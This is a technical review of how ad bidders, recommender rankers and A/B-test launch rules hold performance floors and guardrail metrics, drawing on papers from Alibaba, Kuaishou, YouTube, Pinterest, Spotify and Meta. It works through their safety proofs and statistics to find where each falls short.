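Li and colleagues also present a proof that SEAS meets the floor on average for any exploring policy, but the proof fails when results are random. Suppose the safe policy wins 500 sales in the morning and 500 in the afternoon, and the tolerance is 5%, so the floor is 950 sales. An exploratory morning is equally likely to win 550 or 350. Its average is 450, which makes the forecast for the day 950, so SEAS allows it. After a good morning, SEAS can also allow an exploratory afternoon worth 400, which brings the total down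 to 950. After a bad morning, SEAS returns to the safe policy and the total is 850. The average total is therefore 900, a loss of 10%.

SEAS is flawed because it explores more after good luck but has no way to recover from bad luck. A safer rule would add up the expected loss from each exploratory choice and stop exploring when the total reaches 5%. In the example, the morning's exploration would reach that limit.

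In simulation, SEAS did not fall below the performance floor at any of the six tolerances Li and colleagues tried. The loss was 3.9% at a tolerance of 20%, and there was no loss at tolerances of 10% or less. Policies trained on data from SEAS improved on the starting policy by 10.9%, compared with 3.3% for a fixed zone with $\xi = 0.1$ and 15.2% for exploration without any safety limit.

Part of this advantage comes from exploration that increases the risk for individual advertisers. If the software raises the bid level at random for half an hour, it spends more and then tends to bid lower to compensate, so the day's results are fairly ordinary. Li and colleagues instead alter the policy at the start of the day, so one campaign may bid high all day and another low. This produces more very good days to learn from, but also more very bad ones. They ran it live on 20,000 campaigns in each round,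 and after four rounds the trained policy won 3.59% more value than a fixed baseline. They don't report how much value those campaigns lost to the exploration.

### Back to offline training

Live exploration has not become standard practice, even at Alibaba. *Enhancing Generative Auto-Bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search* (Mou, Lv and colleagues, 2025), which has the same lead author as SORL, trains on a fixed set of logs because of safety concerns. One model plans how a campaign should spend its budget over the day, and another scores the plan. A limit on how sharply plans and scores can change is meant to keep the planner close to cases that the logs cover.

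That limit involves the same kind of constant as SORL's zone, and this time the team reports measurements. The scoring model's target was 1.62, but it measured 2.2. The planner's target was 0.50, and it measured 0.56. The paper treats both as close enough. The scoring model's excess only loosens the theoretical bound, but the planner's excess violates a condition that the bound assumes. The measurements also come from 8,000 sampled pairs of plans, so the true constants could be even larger.

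Training offline avoids losses during exploration, but it doesn't ensure that campaigns meet their targets. In *PRO-Bid*, Wu, Deng and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba's international business trained a bidder on logs and tested it on AuctionNet, a public auction simulator. It exceeded the advertiser's cost target in 22.9% of runs on the standard version and 20.8% on a version with fewer sales, the lowest rates among the nine methods they compared. On the standard version, it exceeded the target this often even though its average cost was 14% below the target. The method that won the most value exceeded the target in 47.9% of runs.

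In a week of live tests, PRO-Bid raised the share of campaigns that met their constraint by 6.18%. The paper omits the actual share as confidential, and the improvement means little without it. The rise could have taken the share from 90% to about 95.6%, or from 50% to about 53%.

Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, does publish the level. *HOBA* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns from live auctions but chooses only among five to ten bidders that engineers have trained offline, making a choice every two minutes. GPT-4o sets limits on the bids once an hour, and another rule usually prevents a bid from changing by more than 20% at a time. *HOBA* treats wider exploration as too dangerous because a badly chosen bid can use up a day's budget within minutes. The conflict with SORL's view of single bids is smaller than it seems, since one bid level can apply to thousands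 of auctions before the software changes it.

Kuaishou tested HOBA on 4,982 campaigns in December 2025. The share of campaigns within the advertiser's target cost, weighted by spending, rose from 90.0% to 93.2%. The paper states that its limits guarantee that every bid meets the budget and cost constraints, but the remaining 6.8% missed the target cost, so the limits don't guarantee this. They allow bids of up to three times the target cost, and a cap on bids can't control how many shoppers buy.

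The weighting favors large advertisers. A small shop that misses its target hardly affects the figure, and HOBA did worse than the old system on campaigns with fewer than three sales a day. A campaign that overshoots its target by 1% also counts the same as one that pays double its target.

### Who pays when a campaign misses its target

The advertiser pays for an overshoot unless the platform refunds the difference. In the SORL exploration test, advertisers got 1.83% fewer sales and spent 0.67% more, so each sale cost them about 2.5% more. The platform collects the spending whether or not it leads to sales, so under a revenue floor this result would have counted as a slight improvement. When the software bids too low, the advertiser misses sales and the platform sells less advertising. Disappointed advertisers may eventually leave, but the platform would lose their business long after collecting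 the extra revenue.

SORL's floor is better than a revenue floor in this respect, because it protects what advertisers get for their money. But it doesn't protect rivals outside the trial, who may have to pay more when thousands of exploring campaigns raise their bids. It also isn't evidence that advertisers agreed to take part. In the checklist attached to their paper, Mou and colleagues marked the questions about consent and risks to participants as not applicable.

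None of these floors accounts for the people who see the ads. A misleading ad that sells well counts as a success in all of these systems, because the reward is sales or their value. Kuaishou measured satisfaction only among advertisers, where it rose from 3.68 to 3.96 out of 5.

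## Holding floors in recommendation ranking

Floors in advertising protect the advertiser, whereas recommendation engineers usually set floors on user responses, such as how often viewers like, share or save a video. These responses reflect users' interests more closely than an advertiser's sales do. Almost any change to the system affects them, so it is easy to break a floor by accident.

### Why an unrelated change can break a floor

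A ranking model makes several predictions about each item it might show, such as the probability that the user will click on it or like it. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and shows the items with the highest totals. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UniRec*, illustrate this with a formula for short videos:

$$\text{score} = 1.5\,P(\text{click}) + 2.0\,P(\text{like}) + 3.0\,P(\text{long view}).$$

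Suppose video A has a 20% chance of a click, an 8% chance of a like and a 30% chance of a long view. For video B, the chances are 20%, 2% and 33%. A scores 1.36 and B scores 1.33, so the user sees A. Engineers then improve the long-view model, which now gives A 28% and B 36%. A's score falls to 1.30, B's rises to 1.42, and the user sees B, which is much less likely to get a like. If this happens often enough, the like rate falls below its floor, although nobody changed the like predictions or their weight. Better models tend to have this effect because their predictions differ more from one item to the next, so they count for more in the ranking.

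A set of weights therefore only makes sense with the predictions it was chosen for. Kong and colleagues at Kuaishou compared two stages of the same system, one that filters thousands of videos and one that ranks those that remain. Copying the second stage's weights into the first didn't produce the closest match between their rankings, because the two stages handle different videos and predict with different accuracy.

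*A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pinterest engineers refresh the ranking model frequently but often leave the weights unchanged for long periods, because choosing new ones can take weeks or months.

### ACT at YouTube

YouTube's ACT (automated constraint targeting) resets the weights automatically. It starts from a ranking score and adds a correction for each secondary metric, using the smallest corrections that keep every metric at its floor:

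$$\min_W \|W\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad S_i(W) \ge \epsilon_i \text{ for every metric } i.$$

Here $W$ is the list of correction weights, $S_i(W)$ is the level of metric $i$ when the system ranks with those weights, and $\epsilon_i$ is the floor. If the original ranking already meets a floor, the weight for that metric is zero. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier YouTube system that also included an algorithm to stabilize the tradeoffs between objectives.

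ACT finds the weights as follows.

1. For a small share of requests, YouTube picks two videos at random from the candidates for that user and shows both in prominent positions.
2. For any set of weights, ACT works out which video in each pair would have ranked higher, and looks up how the viewer responded to it.
3. It averages those responses to estimate the metric. If viewers liked 5,000 of 100,000 higher-ranked videos, the estimated like rate is 5%.
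4. It repeats the estimate over a grid of possible weights and keeps the smallest ones that meet the floor. In production, it handles one metric at a time to save computing.
5. It exports the new ranking formula and starts again, for example every day.

Any number of weights can be tested on the recorded pairs, so most bad settings never reach a user. *A/B Agent* (2026) describes a riskier approach, in which an AI agent tunes a shopping platform through live A/B tests. Its first two strategies raised sales by 1.1% and 2.6% but worsened the guardrail metrics by an average of 0.405% and 0.343%. The third strategy was the first to improve them on average.

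ACT's random pairs also put some users at risk, and no floor limits that risk. The risk is small because the system has already selected the pool of videos for the user, and showing a whole list in random order would be worse. Pinterest randomizes the weights instead of the items on at most 1.25% of requests.

ACT calculates separate weights for the production system and for every experiment. Chang and colleagues wanted this so that a team couldn't mistake a sacrifice of a secondary metric for a real gain in the main one. But it also means an A/B test may show no harm from a change that would have been harmful without the correction.

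### What the live tests showed

To test ACT, Chang and colleagues altered YouTube's ranking model to lower a secondary metric, which they describe only as a video property. In a live experiment, the metric fell by 13.40% with fixed weights and by 2.25% with ACT.

ACT therefore prevented about five-sixths of the drop. The remaining 2.25% drop was too large to be chance (95% confidence interval: 2.18% to 2.32%). For comparison, routine retraining typically moves the metric by 0.8%. The paper doesn't give the level of the floor, so readers can't tell whether the metric fell below it. It also doesn't report how much, if at all, the correction reduced predicted long-term satisfaction, which was the main objective.

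A test on another metric, which concerns how the system ranks different video formats, provides less evidence. The altered model was again supposed to lower the metric, but with fixed weights the metric rose by 0.39%. ACT brought the change back to about zero, which fits the rule of using the smallest possible weights but doesn't test whether ACT can hold a floor.

ACT compares the floor with a single best estimate and leaves no margin for error. It picks the smallest weights that pass, so the estimate usually ends up just above the floor. If the estimate is right on average, the true value is then about as likely to be below the floor as above it. With a floor of a 5% like rate and 100,000 pairs, the standard error is about 0.07 percentage points, so ACT would need an estimate of about 5.11% to be 95% confident of meeting the floor. Repeating the search every day lets random errors partly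 cancel out, but it doesn't correct an estimate that is consistently too high.

Consistent errors are plausible because the estimate comes from choices between two random videos, while the real system picks the best few from a large pool. Chang and colleagues checked the estimate against 100 past A/B tests and found a correlation of 0.82 with the live changes in the first metric. This is good evidence that the estimate is useful, but it doesn't rule out consistent errors, because an estimate that always predicted half of the true drop would have a perfect correlation.

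Pinterest's system chooses weights for each request. Zhou and colleagues tested three versions on the least active users and predicted that saves would rise by 4.87%, 3.12% and 0.70%. In live tests, saves changed by +1.70%, −1.42% and −2.44%. The predicted and measured changes have a correlation of 0.93, yet two of the three versions lowered saves. With only three versions, and 1% of traffic for each, some of this may be chance. The version that lowered saves by 1.42% in this group raised them by 0.36% among all users, so a floor under the overall average wouldn't have caught the drop.

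Leaving a margin is possible in practice. In *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*, Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024) use a pessimistic lower bound on the main metric to choose ranking weights at the social media company ShareChat. They warn that such bounds are too optimistic when calculated the usual way, and propose a correction. ACT could apply this approach to its secondary metrics, though doing so would lower the main metric somewhat.

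### Switching only when the new ranking is clearly better

ACT adjusts the weights on existing predictions. A platform may also want to replace the ranking policy altogether, or show items that have no track record. Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, propose the Safe Exploration Algorithm (SEA) for replacing a policy. It trains a new policy on the production system's logs while users continue to see the old one. It estimates the new policy's reward by

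$$\hat R(\pi) = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{p_i}\, r_i,$$

where $r_i$ is the reward in round $i$, $p_i$ is the probability with which the system in use made its choice $a_i$ for user $x_i$, and $\pi(a_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the new policy would have made the same choice. If the old policy shows a result 10% of the time and the new one would show it 30% of the time, each click on it counts three times.

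SEA switches to a new policy only when the lower confidence bound on its performance reaches the upper bound on the current policy's. If the current policy's click rate is between 4.8% and 5.2%, and the new one's is between 5.1% and 5.7%, SEA keeps the current policy. This rule is stricter than a conservative bandit with a 10% tolerance because it allows no expected loss. After a switch, the new policy makes different choices and so collects data that the old one never would have.

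SEA's safety proof is weaker than it looks, because its guarantee covers only one check at a time and SEA runs a check every round. With the researchers' settings, each check has at least a 90% probability of avoiding a switch to a worse policy. SEA also evaluates each new policy on the same data used to train it. Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025) use a similar bound in *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*. They point out that the bound is valid only if the policy is independent of the data used to check it, so they train on one half of the data and check on the other.

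All of SEA's results come from simulations, which used classification tasks and search results with artificial clicks. SEA never fell below the baseline, and its delay in switching from the old policy often reduced performance only slightly. In one classification task, it still used the old policy after 1,000 rounds, but after a million it had achieved about 96% of the gain of an ordinary UCB algorithm. But when clicks were almost random, it never switched in two of the three search datasets.

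Jagerman and colleagues also tried a version that compares the two best estimates and ignores the confidence bounds, much as ACT does. It was just as safe in every simulation and often earned more. This is weak evidence that platforms can do without the bounds, because they had trained the baseline on only 0.1–1% of the available data, and almost any policy that learned from more data would have improved on it.

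### Showing items without a track record

SEA can't estimate the reward for a song that came out this morning, since the old policy had no chance of showing it. Kiyohara and colleagues address this problem. Their basic method, Safe OPG, trains a policy whose lower bound on reward must exceed 95% of the old policy's reward. If the bound is too low, training increases a penalty that pushes the policy towards old choices that earned rewards, and if the bound is above the floor, the penalty shrinks.

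In a simulation based on movie ratings, with 800 old movies and 200 new ones, Safe OPG met the floor but hardly ever showed a new movie. Its lower bound uses only logged rewards, so every showing of a new item counts as zero, just as an unseen page does in Conservative UCB.

Their extended method, DEPSUE, deploys several policies in turn and carries any surplus forward. If $C$ is the floor for one deployment, the $k$-th policy has to satisfy

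$$V_-(\pi_k) + \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} \hat V(\pi_j) > kC,$$

where $V_-$ is the lower bound on its reward and $\hat V(\pi_j)$ is the average reward that an earlier policy actually earned. Suppose the old system earns 100 and the floor is 95. If the first new policy earns 105, the second has to guarantee only 85, which leaves room for some new items.

As with any cumulative floor, the surplus leaves later users less protected. If four policies in a row earn 105 each, the fifth has to guarantee only 55, so its users could get recommendations just over half as good as the old system's without the total falling below the floor.

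A harder simulation used 10,000 labels for Wikipedia articles as items, 2,000 of them new. It compared DEPSUE with a simple rule that shows random new items 5% of the time and otherwise follows the old policy. Each cell gives the share of new items shown, followed by the reward as a percentage of the old policy's.

| Old policy | Simple 5% rule | DEPSUE, one deployment | DEPSUE, five deployments |
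| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor | 5.0%; 99.2% | 9.1%; 109.4% | 10.8%; 103.2% |
| Medium | 5.0%; 98.4% | 3.2%; 109.9% | 6.7%; 101.0% |
| Near-optimal | 5.0%; 97.8% | 1.1%; 103.8% | 2.4%; 96.8% |

DEPSUE was clearly better when the old policy was poor. When the old policy was near-optimal, the simple rule showed more than twice as many new items as DEPSUE over five deployments, and earned more. It also met the floor in all 30 runs, while DEPSUE fell below it in two runs. A company with a well-tuned recommender is in the near-optimal case. Like showing Zonlex's new pages to only 10% of visitors, the simple rule caps the average loss without confidence bounds.

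Kuaishou uses something close to the simple rule on live users. *ConAlign* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a permanent stream of random videos. With a small fixed probability, the system picks a video at random from the full candidate pool and inserts it at a random position in the user's feed. Users' responses help train the model that makes the final recommendations, so it also learns about videos the normal ranking would have passed over.

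### Training a ranking policy under constraints

Engineers can also build the floors into training. *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Xue and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that Kuaishou has fully launched. Its stated goal is to maximize watch time while keeping other responses, such as shares and comments, above set minimums.

A common approach combines all viewer responses into a weighted sum, but rare responses then have little effect on the total. In Kuaishou's public dataset, viewers comment on 0.24% of videos and press the "hate" button on 0.048%, while every view produces a watch time. In an offline test, the weighted-sum method increased estimated watch time by 1.7% and "hate" responses by 28%.

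Cai and colleagues instead train one policy to earn the secondary responses, then train another to maximize watch time, with a penalty for choices that differ from the first policy's. In offline tests, this method increased watch time by 2.2% and cut "hate" responses by 19%. However, the final training rule doesn't include the minimums from the original goal. The penalty's strength is fixed, so it doesn't increase when shares or comments fall too low.

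For the live test, Kuaishou trained each policy for a couple of days, froze it, and compared it with the platform's default ranking within a single day.

| Policy | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
| Secondary responses only | +0.117% | +5.008% | +1.952% | −0.101% |
| Two-stage method | +0.379% | +3.376% | +1.733% | −0.619% |

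The two-stage method did better than the weighted sum on every measure, but comments still fell by 0.619%. Cai and colleagues consider changes of 1% in these responses statistically significant, so the fall could be due to chance, but the test was also too small to show that comments had held steady. The live results also leave out the "hate" button, the response closest to a report of harm.

UniRec, a more recent system at Kuaishou, also has no explicit floors. It trains both ranking stages together. Long videos collect more watch time because they are long, so a model can raise its score by recommending more of them, whether or not people prefer them. To guard against this, UniRec compares videos with others of similar length. In a nine-week A/B test, it increased watch time by 0.675% and the number of active users by 0.189%, and Kuaishou has fully deployed it.

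A system from Spotify does have an explicit minimum. Moor, Kretschman and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Primal-Dual Decoding for Multiobjective Generative Recommender Systems*, build playlists one track at a time, with a target for how many tracks come from a designated group. A weight $\lambda$ gives these tracks a bonus, and the system updates it after each choice:

$$\lambda_k = \lambda_0 \exp\Bigl\{-\eta \sum_{j=1}^{k} \bigl(b_j - R/K\bigr)\Bigr\}.$$

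Here $b_j$ is 1 if track $j$ belongs to the group and 0 otherwise, $R$ is the target, $K$ is the length of the playlist, and $\eta$ controls how strongly the weight reacts. With a target of three tracks out of ten and $\eta = 1$, each track from outside the group raises the weight by 35%, and each track from the group halves it. The proof limits how far a playlist can fall short of its target but doesn't rule out a shortfall. A larger $\eta$ tightens this limit but risks selecting tracks that suit the listener less well.

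The target applies to every playlist, so a surplus for one listener can't make up for a shortfall for another. This is possible because each track's group membership is known before anyone listens. YouTube's floors depend on how viewers respond, which ACT can estimate only as an average over many people.

In a live test with about a million users, the designated group's share of listening rose by 5.44%, compared with 3.60% when the weight was fixed. Total listening time didn't fall. People skipped 0.16% more tracks than with the ordinary system, compared with 0.42% more for the fixed weight. Moor and colleagues don't say what the designated tracks have in common "for sensitivity reasons", so outsiders can't tell whether the minimum serves listeners, artists or the company.

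## Deciding a launch from an A/B test with guardrail metrics

In Kuaishou's two-stage ranking test, comments fell by 0.619%. Chance could explain a change of roughly 1%, so the data are consistent with a true change anywhere from a 1.6% fall to a 0.4% rise. A team that reads "no significant drop" as "no drop" would launch on this evidence, even though the launch may reduce comments by as much as 1.6%.

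*Neutral Is Not Free* (Alcain, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, reports that most experimentation platforms treat a change that is only supposed to do no damage as safe if the confidence interval for its effect includes zero. The less data a team collects, the wider the interval and the easier the test is to pass. Suppose a change really lowers a metric by 1%. If the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the estimate) is also 1%, the change passes 83% of the time. With sixteen times as many users, the standard error shrinks to 0.25% and the change passes only 2% of the time. A very large test, however, flags drops too small to matter.

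### Two tests with opposite burdens of proof

Schultzberg, in *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics*, describes the two tests that teams at Spotify use. An inferiority test looks for evidence of harm, and the team launches if it finds none. A non-inferiority test looks for evidence that any harm is smaller than a margin chosen in advance, and the team launches only if it finds that evidence. Let $\hat\delta$ be the estimated change in the guardrail metric (negative if it got worse), $s$ the standard error and $m$ the non-inferiority margin. If each test may be wrong 5% of the time, the conditions are

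$$\text{inferior if } \hat\delta + 1.645\,s < 0, \qquad \text{non-inferior if } \hat\delta - 1.645\,s > -m.$$

Kuaishou's comments metric passes the inferiority test but fails the non-inferiority test. With a standard error of about 0.5%, the upper limit is a rise of 0.2%, so the inferiority test detects no harm. The lower limit is a fall of 1.5%, which is larger than the 1% margin, so the launch fails the non-inferiority test. When data are scarce, a change passes an inferiority test but fails a non-inferiority test, so passing the non-inferiority test is much better evidence of safety, at least for the metric in question.

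A metric can also test as both inferior and non-inferior. If the estimate is a fall of 0.5% with a standard error of 0.1%, the true fall is probably between 0.34% and 0.66%, which is clearly above zero and below a 1% margin. With 5% error rates, this can happen only when the standard error is below 30% of the margin, so it happens mostly in large tests or with wide margins.

Medicine has used non-inferiority trials for much longer, and a verdict alone can mislead there too. *Empirical Consequences of Current Recommendations for the Design and Interpretation of Noninferiority Trials* (2017) describes a trial of antibiotics against surgery for appendicitis. Surgery did better by 27 percentage points (95% confidence interval 21.3 to 32.9), but under the usual rules the result was "inconclusive" because the interval included the non-inferiority margin. Anyone judging a launch should therefore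 look at the estimate and its interval as well as the verdict.

### Choosing the margin

The margin is the most damage the company will accept. Schultzberg thinks most of the benefit of non-inferiority testing comes from making teams discuss that number. Drug regulators use two criteria to set it, according to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (2014). A new drug should keep a good part of the old one's effect, typically at least half, and it shouldn't be worse by more than doctors would find acceptable. The stricter of the two applies. Platforms have no regulator requiring either criterion, and the first has no obvious equivalent for them.

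A product team with a deadline also has a reason to choose a wide margin, because a narrower one requires more users. To give a harmless change an 80% chance of passing, the standard error must be no more than 40% of the margin, so halving the margin takes four times as many users. The same medical study raises the possibility that researchers choose wide margins for the same reason, to avoid the time and cost of huge trials.

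The size of a margin also depends on whether it is absolute or relative. Spotify's glossary explains a 1% margin on the crash rate as a rise of up to one percentage point, whereas Schultzberg's post treats margins as relative to the control group. If 0.5% of users in the control group experience a crash, a relative margin of 1% allows a rise to 0.505%, while a margin of one percentage point allows a rise to 1.5%, three times the control group's share.

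### Airbnb's three rules

Airbnb uses neither test in its pure form. InfoQ's January 2021 account describes Airbnb's three rules for sending an experiment to the affected teams for review.

1. The impact rule flags an estimated drop larger than a threshold $t$.
2. The power rule flags a test that is too imprecise, for example one with a standard error of $0.8t$ or more.
3. The significance rule flags any statistically significant drop, however small. It is meant for especially sensitive metrics such as revenue.

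The first rule uses only the estimate, so its reliability depends entirely on the second rule. The table gives the chance that the impact rule flags a change, first at the lowest precision the example allows and then with four times as many users.

| True change in the metric | Flagged, standard error $0.8t$ | Flagged, standard error $0.4t$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11% | 0.6% |
| Drop of $0.5t$ | 27% | 11% |
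| Drop of $t$ | 50% | 50% |
| Drop of $1.5t$ | 73% | 89% |
| Drop of $2t$ | 89% | 99.4% |

At the loosest precision, a drop twice the threshold passes the guardrail about 11% of the time. A drop equal to the threshold passes half the time, no matter how much data is collected. So a threshold of 1% shouldn't be read as a promise that no launch lowers the metric by more than 1%. To make that promise, Airbnb would need a non-inferiority test with a margin of $t$, which takes about four times as many users at 80% power.

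The significance rule adds nothing at the loosest precision, because a drop must reach about $1.3t$ to be significant and the impact rule already flags drops that large. It starts to matter when the standard error falls below about $0.6t$, and it matters a lot for revenue in a big experiment.

These error rates assume that the team reads the result once, at the planned end of the test. They also assume that one group's treatment doesn't affect the other group. *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (2026) tries to avoid this second assumption.

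The figures of about 25 experiments flagged and about five stopped each month come from the same 2021 report, so they may not describe Airbnb today. They are also hard to interpret without the total number of experiments. If every test had one guardrail and the loosest precision, 240 harmless changes would produce 25 flags by chance. The 20 or so experiments that went ahead after review could have been mostly false alarms, or mostly real losses that someone decided were worth it.

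Microsoft (2021) sets a higher threshold for alerts. Its platform treats a metric as within its allowed range by default and alerts the team only when there is significant evidence otherwise. For example, Bing's alert for clicks on a page requires a significant drop of 5% or more. The company runs tens of thousands of tests a year, some with thousands of metrics, so alerting on every significant drop would make the real problems hard to find. This approach is sensible for catching disasters, but the absence of an alert is very weak evidence that a change is harmless.

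The next table applies all four approaches to the same results, with a threshold, margin or allowed drop of 1% and error rates of 5%.

| Estimate | Standard error | Inferiority test | Non-inferiority test | Airbnb's rules | Microsoft's alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.7% | Launch | Hold | Launch | None |
| −0.5% | 0.1% | Hold | Launch | Review, if the significance rule applies | None |
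| −1.1% | 0.7% | Launch | Hold | Review | None |
| −1.5% | 0.2% | Hold | Hold | Review | Alert |

They agree only on the last row. "The change passed its guardrails" could describe any of the first three.

### Spotify's rule for several guardrails

Most experiments have more than one guardrail, so a company also needs a rule for combining them. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, set out the one that Spotify's platform uses. It recommends a launch only if

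1. at least one success metric has significantly improved,
2. every guardrail metric has passed a non-inferiority test,
3. no metric has significantly worsened, and
4. no check on the experiment itself has failed, such as the check for a lopsided split between the groups.

Under the third condition, the platform advises against launching if a guardrail metric is found to be both inferior and non-inferior. Schultzberg and colleagues include this condition partly to protect against teams choosing needlessly large margins.

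Statisticians usually make each test stricter as the number of tests grows, to keep false alarms rare. This is right for success metrics, because one chance improvement is enough to satisfy the launch rule, but wrong for guardrails, because a change must pass all of them to launch. A false positive in a non-inferiority test means passing a metric that has really fallen by at least the margin. If a change lowers podcast listening by the full margin, it passes that test at most 5% of the time, and adding guardrails for other metrics can't raise this figure.

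What does accumulate is the risk of rejecting harmless changes. If each guardrail has 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of clearing a change that does nothing to it, the chance of clearing five independent guardrails is

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33.$$

If ten independent tests each have 80% power, the chance that all ten succeed when they should is 11%. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore correct for false negatives. To get 80% overall power with $G$ guardrails, they design each test for a power of $1 - 0.2/(G+1)$, which is 96.7% for five guardrails. By the usual sample-size formula, a test at 96.7% power needs almost twice as many users as one at 80%.

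The simulations ran the rule 100,000 times per setting, with five success metrics and five guardrails. When a change was truly good and the metrics were independent, the platform recommended launching it 26% of the time with no correction, 32% with the usual correction for false positives, and 86% with the proposed correction. When the metrics were strongly correlated, these figures rose to 62%, 76% and 95%.

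In the paper's non-inferiority test, a false negative is a harmless change that fails, so this correction protects product teams from losing good ideas. The 5% error rate, which the correction doesn't change, protects users against a drop as large as the margin. Spotify's glossary mistakenly describes a false negative on a guardrail as a missed regression and presents the correction as a defense against that.

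The third condition works differently. Every additional metric is another chance of a false alarm, so Spotify splits the permitted false-alarm rate among all the tests for worsening and for experiment quality. Adding metrics therefore weakens the protection for each one. In the simulation, 14 tests shared 5%, which left 0.36% each. The measured worsening in a metric then has to reach 2.7 standard errors to set off an alarm, compared with 1.6 for a single test. A true worsening of 2.7 standard errors goes unnoticed half the time, whereas a single test would miss it 15% of the time.

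In the paper's example of a typical experiment, minutes of podcast listening get a non-inferiority test, while the share of users with a crash gets only an inferiority test, which checks for worsening. Crashes are the most direct record of a bad experience among the example's metrics, yet they get the weaker standard of proof. Schultzberg and colleagues explain that an inferiority test needs no margin, so the company can apply it to every experiment automatically. They acknowledge that failing to detect worsening is no evidence that none occurred, and note that any metric tested this way could become a full guardrail. According to Schultzberg's post, which Spotify last updated in May 2026, most teams begin with inferiority tests, and almost all use non-inferiority tests for their guardrails within a year.

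### Limiting the expected loss of neutral launches

Many launches aren't meant to improve any metric. A team moves code to a new system or upgrades a software library, and uses the A/B test only to confirm that users won't notice. Alcain and colleagues call these neutral launches. They consider the non-inferiority test rigorous but often impractical, because the margins for such changes are small and small margins require very large samples. Teams then check instead whether the interval includes zero.

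The paper, from October 2026, proposes a limit on the expected loss instead. This is the chance that the change does harm, multiplied by the average size of the harm if it does:

$$\text{expected loss} = s\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\hat\delta}{s}\right) - \hat\delta\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\hat\delta}{s}\right),$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and $\Phi$ is the area under it to the left of that point. The formula assumes that before the test, every size of effect was equally plausible. It needs only the estimate and standard error, which platforms already report.

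An expected loss above 1% of the metric blocks the launch, and one between 0.3% and 1% sends it to human reviewers. If the estimate is zero, the expected loss is 0.4 times the standard error, so a test with a standard error of 1% goes to review even though its estimate shows no drop. If a test finds a drop of 0.1% with a standard error of 0.03%, the interval excludes zero, but the expected loss is only 0.1% and the change can launch. Both decisions seem better than those of the old rule.

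The evidence for these thresholds is thin. Alcain and colleagues took 17 past experiments at Meta, of which a committee of experts had launched 14 and blocked three, and chose the 1% limit because it reproduced those decisions. When they left out each experiment in turn and set the limit using the other 16, it matched all 14 launches and two of the three blocks. Blocking any change with at least an 80% probability of harm did equally well, because the tests had similar precision. Agreement with the committee doesn't show that the committee was right, and the paper doesn't report what happened to users after the 14 launches.

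The paper's figures imply a standard error of about 1.05% for these experiments, which is enough to calculate how the rule would treat new ones.

| True effect of the change | Launched without review | Sent to review | Blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Drop of 1% | 11% | 34% | 54% |

At that precision, the rule blocks one in five harmless migrations and lets one in nine migrations that lower the metric by 1% launch without review. If a team tests five versions that each lower the metric by 1%, the chance that at least one launches without review rises to 45%. Alcain and colleagues call this a "safe" winner's curse and suggest using past launches to correct estimates that look good through luck.

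Limiting the harm from each launch also doesn't limit the total harm. Suppose a platform makes 50 neutral launches in a year, each of which lowers daily use by 0.1%, and tests every one with a standard error of 0.1%. About 98% of them would pass without a review, but by the end of the year daily use would be 4.9% lower, since $0.999^{50} \approx 0.951$.

The company could catch this by adding up the estimates. Their sum would be a loss of about 5%, with a standard error of only 0.7%. The company should add the estimates rather than the expected losses, because an expected loss is never negative. Even fifty launches with no effect would have expected losses that add up to about 2.8%.

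Small losses are likely to matter more as launches take less work to produce. In three weeks at Kuaishou, three AI workers in the *AgentX* system turned 374 ideas into 10 changes ready to launch. At that pace, they would produce about 170 a year.

Medical researchers call the same problem bio-creep. *A victim of its own progress* (2026), a paper on migraine drugs, describes how drug B can be slightly worse than drug A, and drug C slightly worse than B, even though each new drug is judged acceptable in its trial. Most of these trials have no untreated group that would reveal the loss (Cuzick and Sasieni, 2022, *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials*). The migraine paper proposes basing the margin partly on the first drug's original results against a placebo. A platform can do the equivalent by measuring the margin from a fixed past version of the product.

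With several guardrails, a company can apply the limit to the highest expected loss among the metrics or to a weighted sum of their expected losses. Alcain and colleagues recommend the first option for non-negotiable metrics, such as server errors. In a weighted sum, a gain in one metric can't cancel a loss in another, because expected losses are never negative. But someone has to choose the weights, and a low enough weight on complaints would make them irrelevant to the decision.

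The method suits ordinary new features less well than migrations. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) finds that deciding by expected loss is optimal only if launching a change with no effect has no downside. In its simulations, a more demanding rule did better once each launch carried a penalty of about 2% of a typical effect. A migration usually has some benefit outside the metrics that offsets this penalty, whereas a feature with no effect only adds code to maintain.

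### What Spotify's 42% counts

Spotify defines its 42% rollback rate inconsistently. In *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, a company blog post from July, Rydberg (2026) first attributes all of the rollbacks to guardrail metrics that detected regressions. A few paragraphs later, the 42% also includes changes that didn't improve their target metric. In *The Real ROI of Experimentation* (2026), Rydberg returns to the first definition and credits each rollback with preventing a regression from reaching 750 million users.

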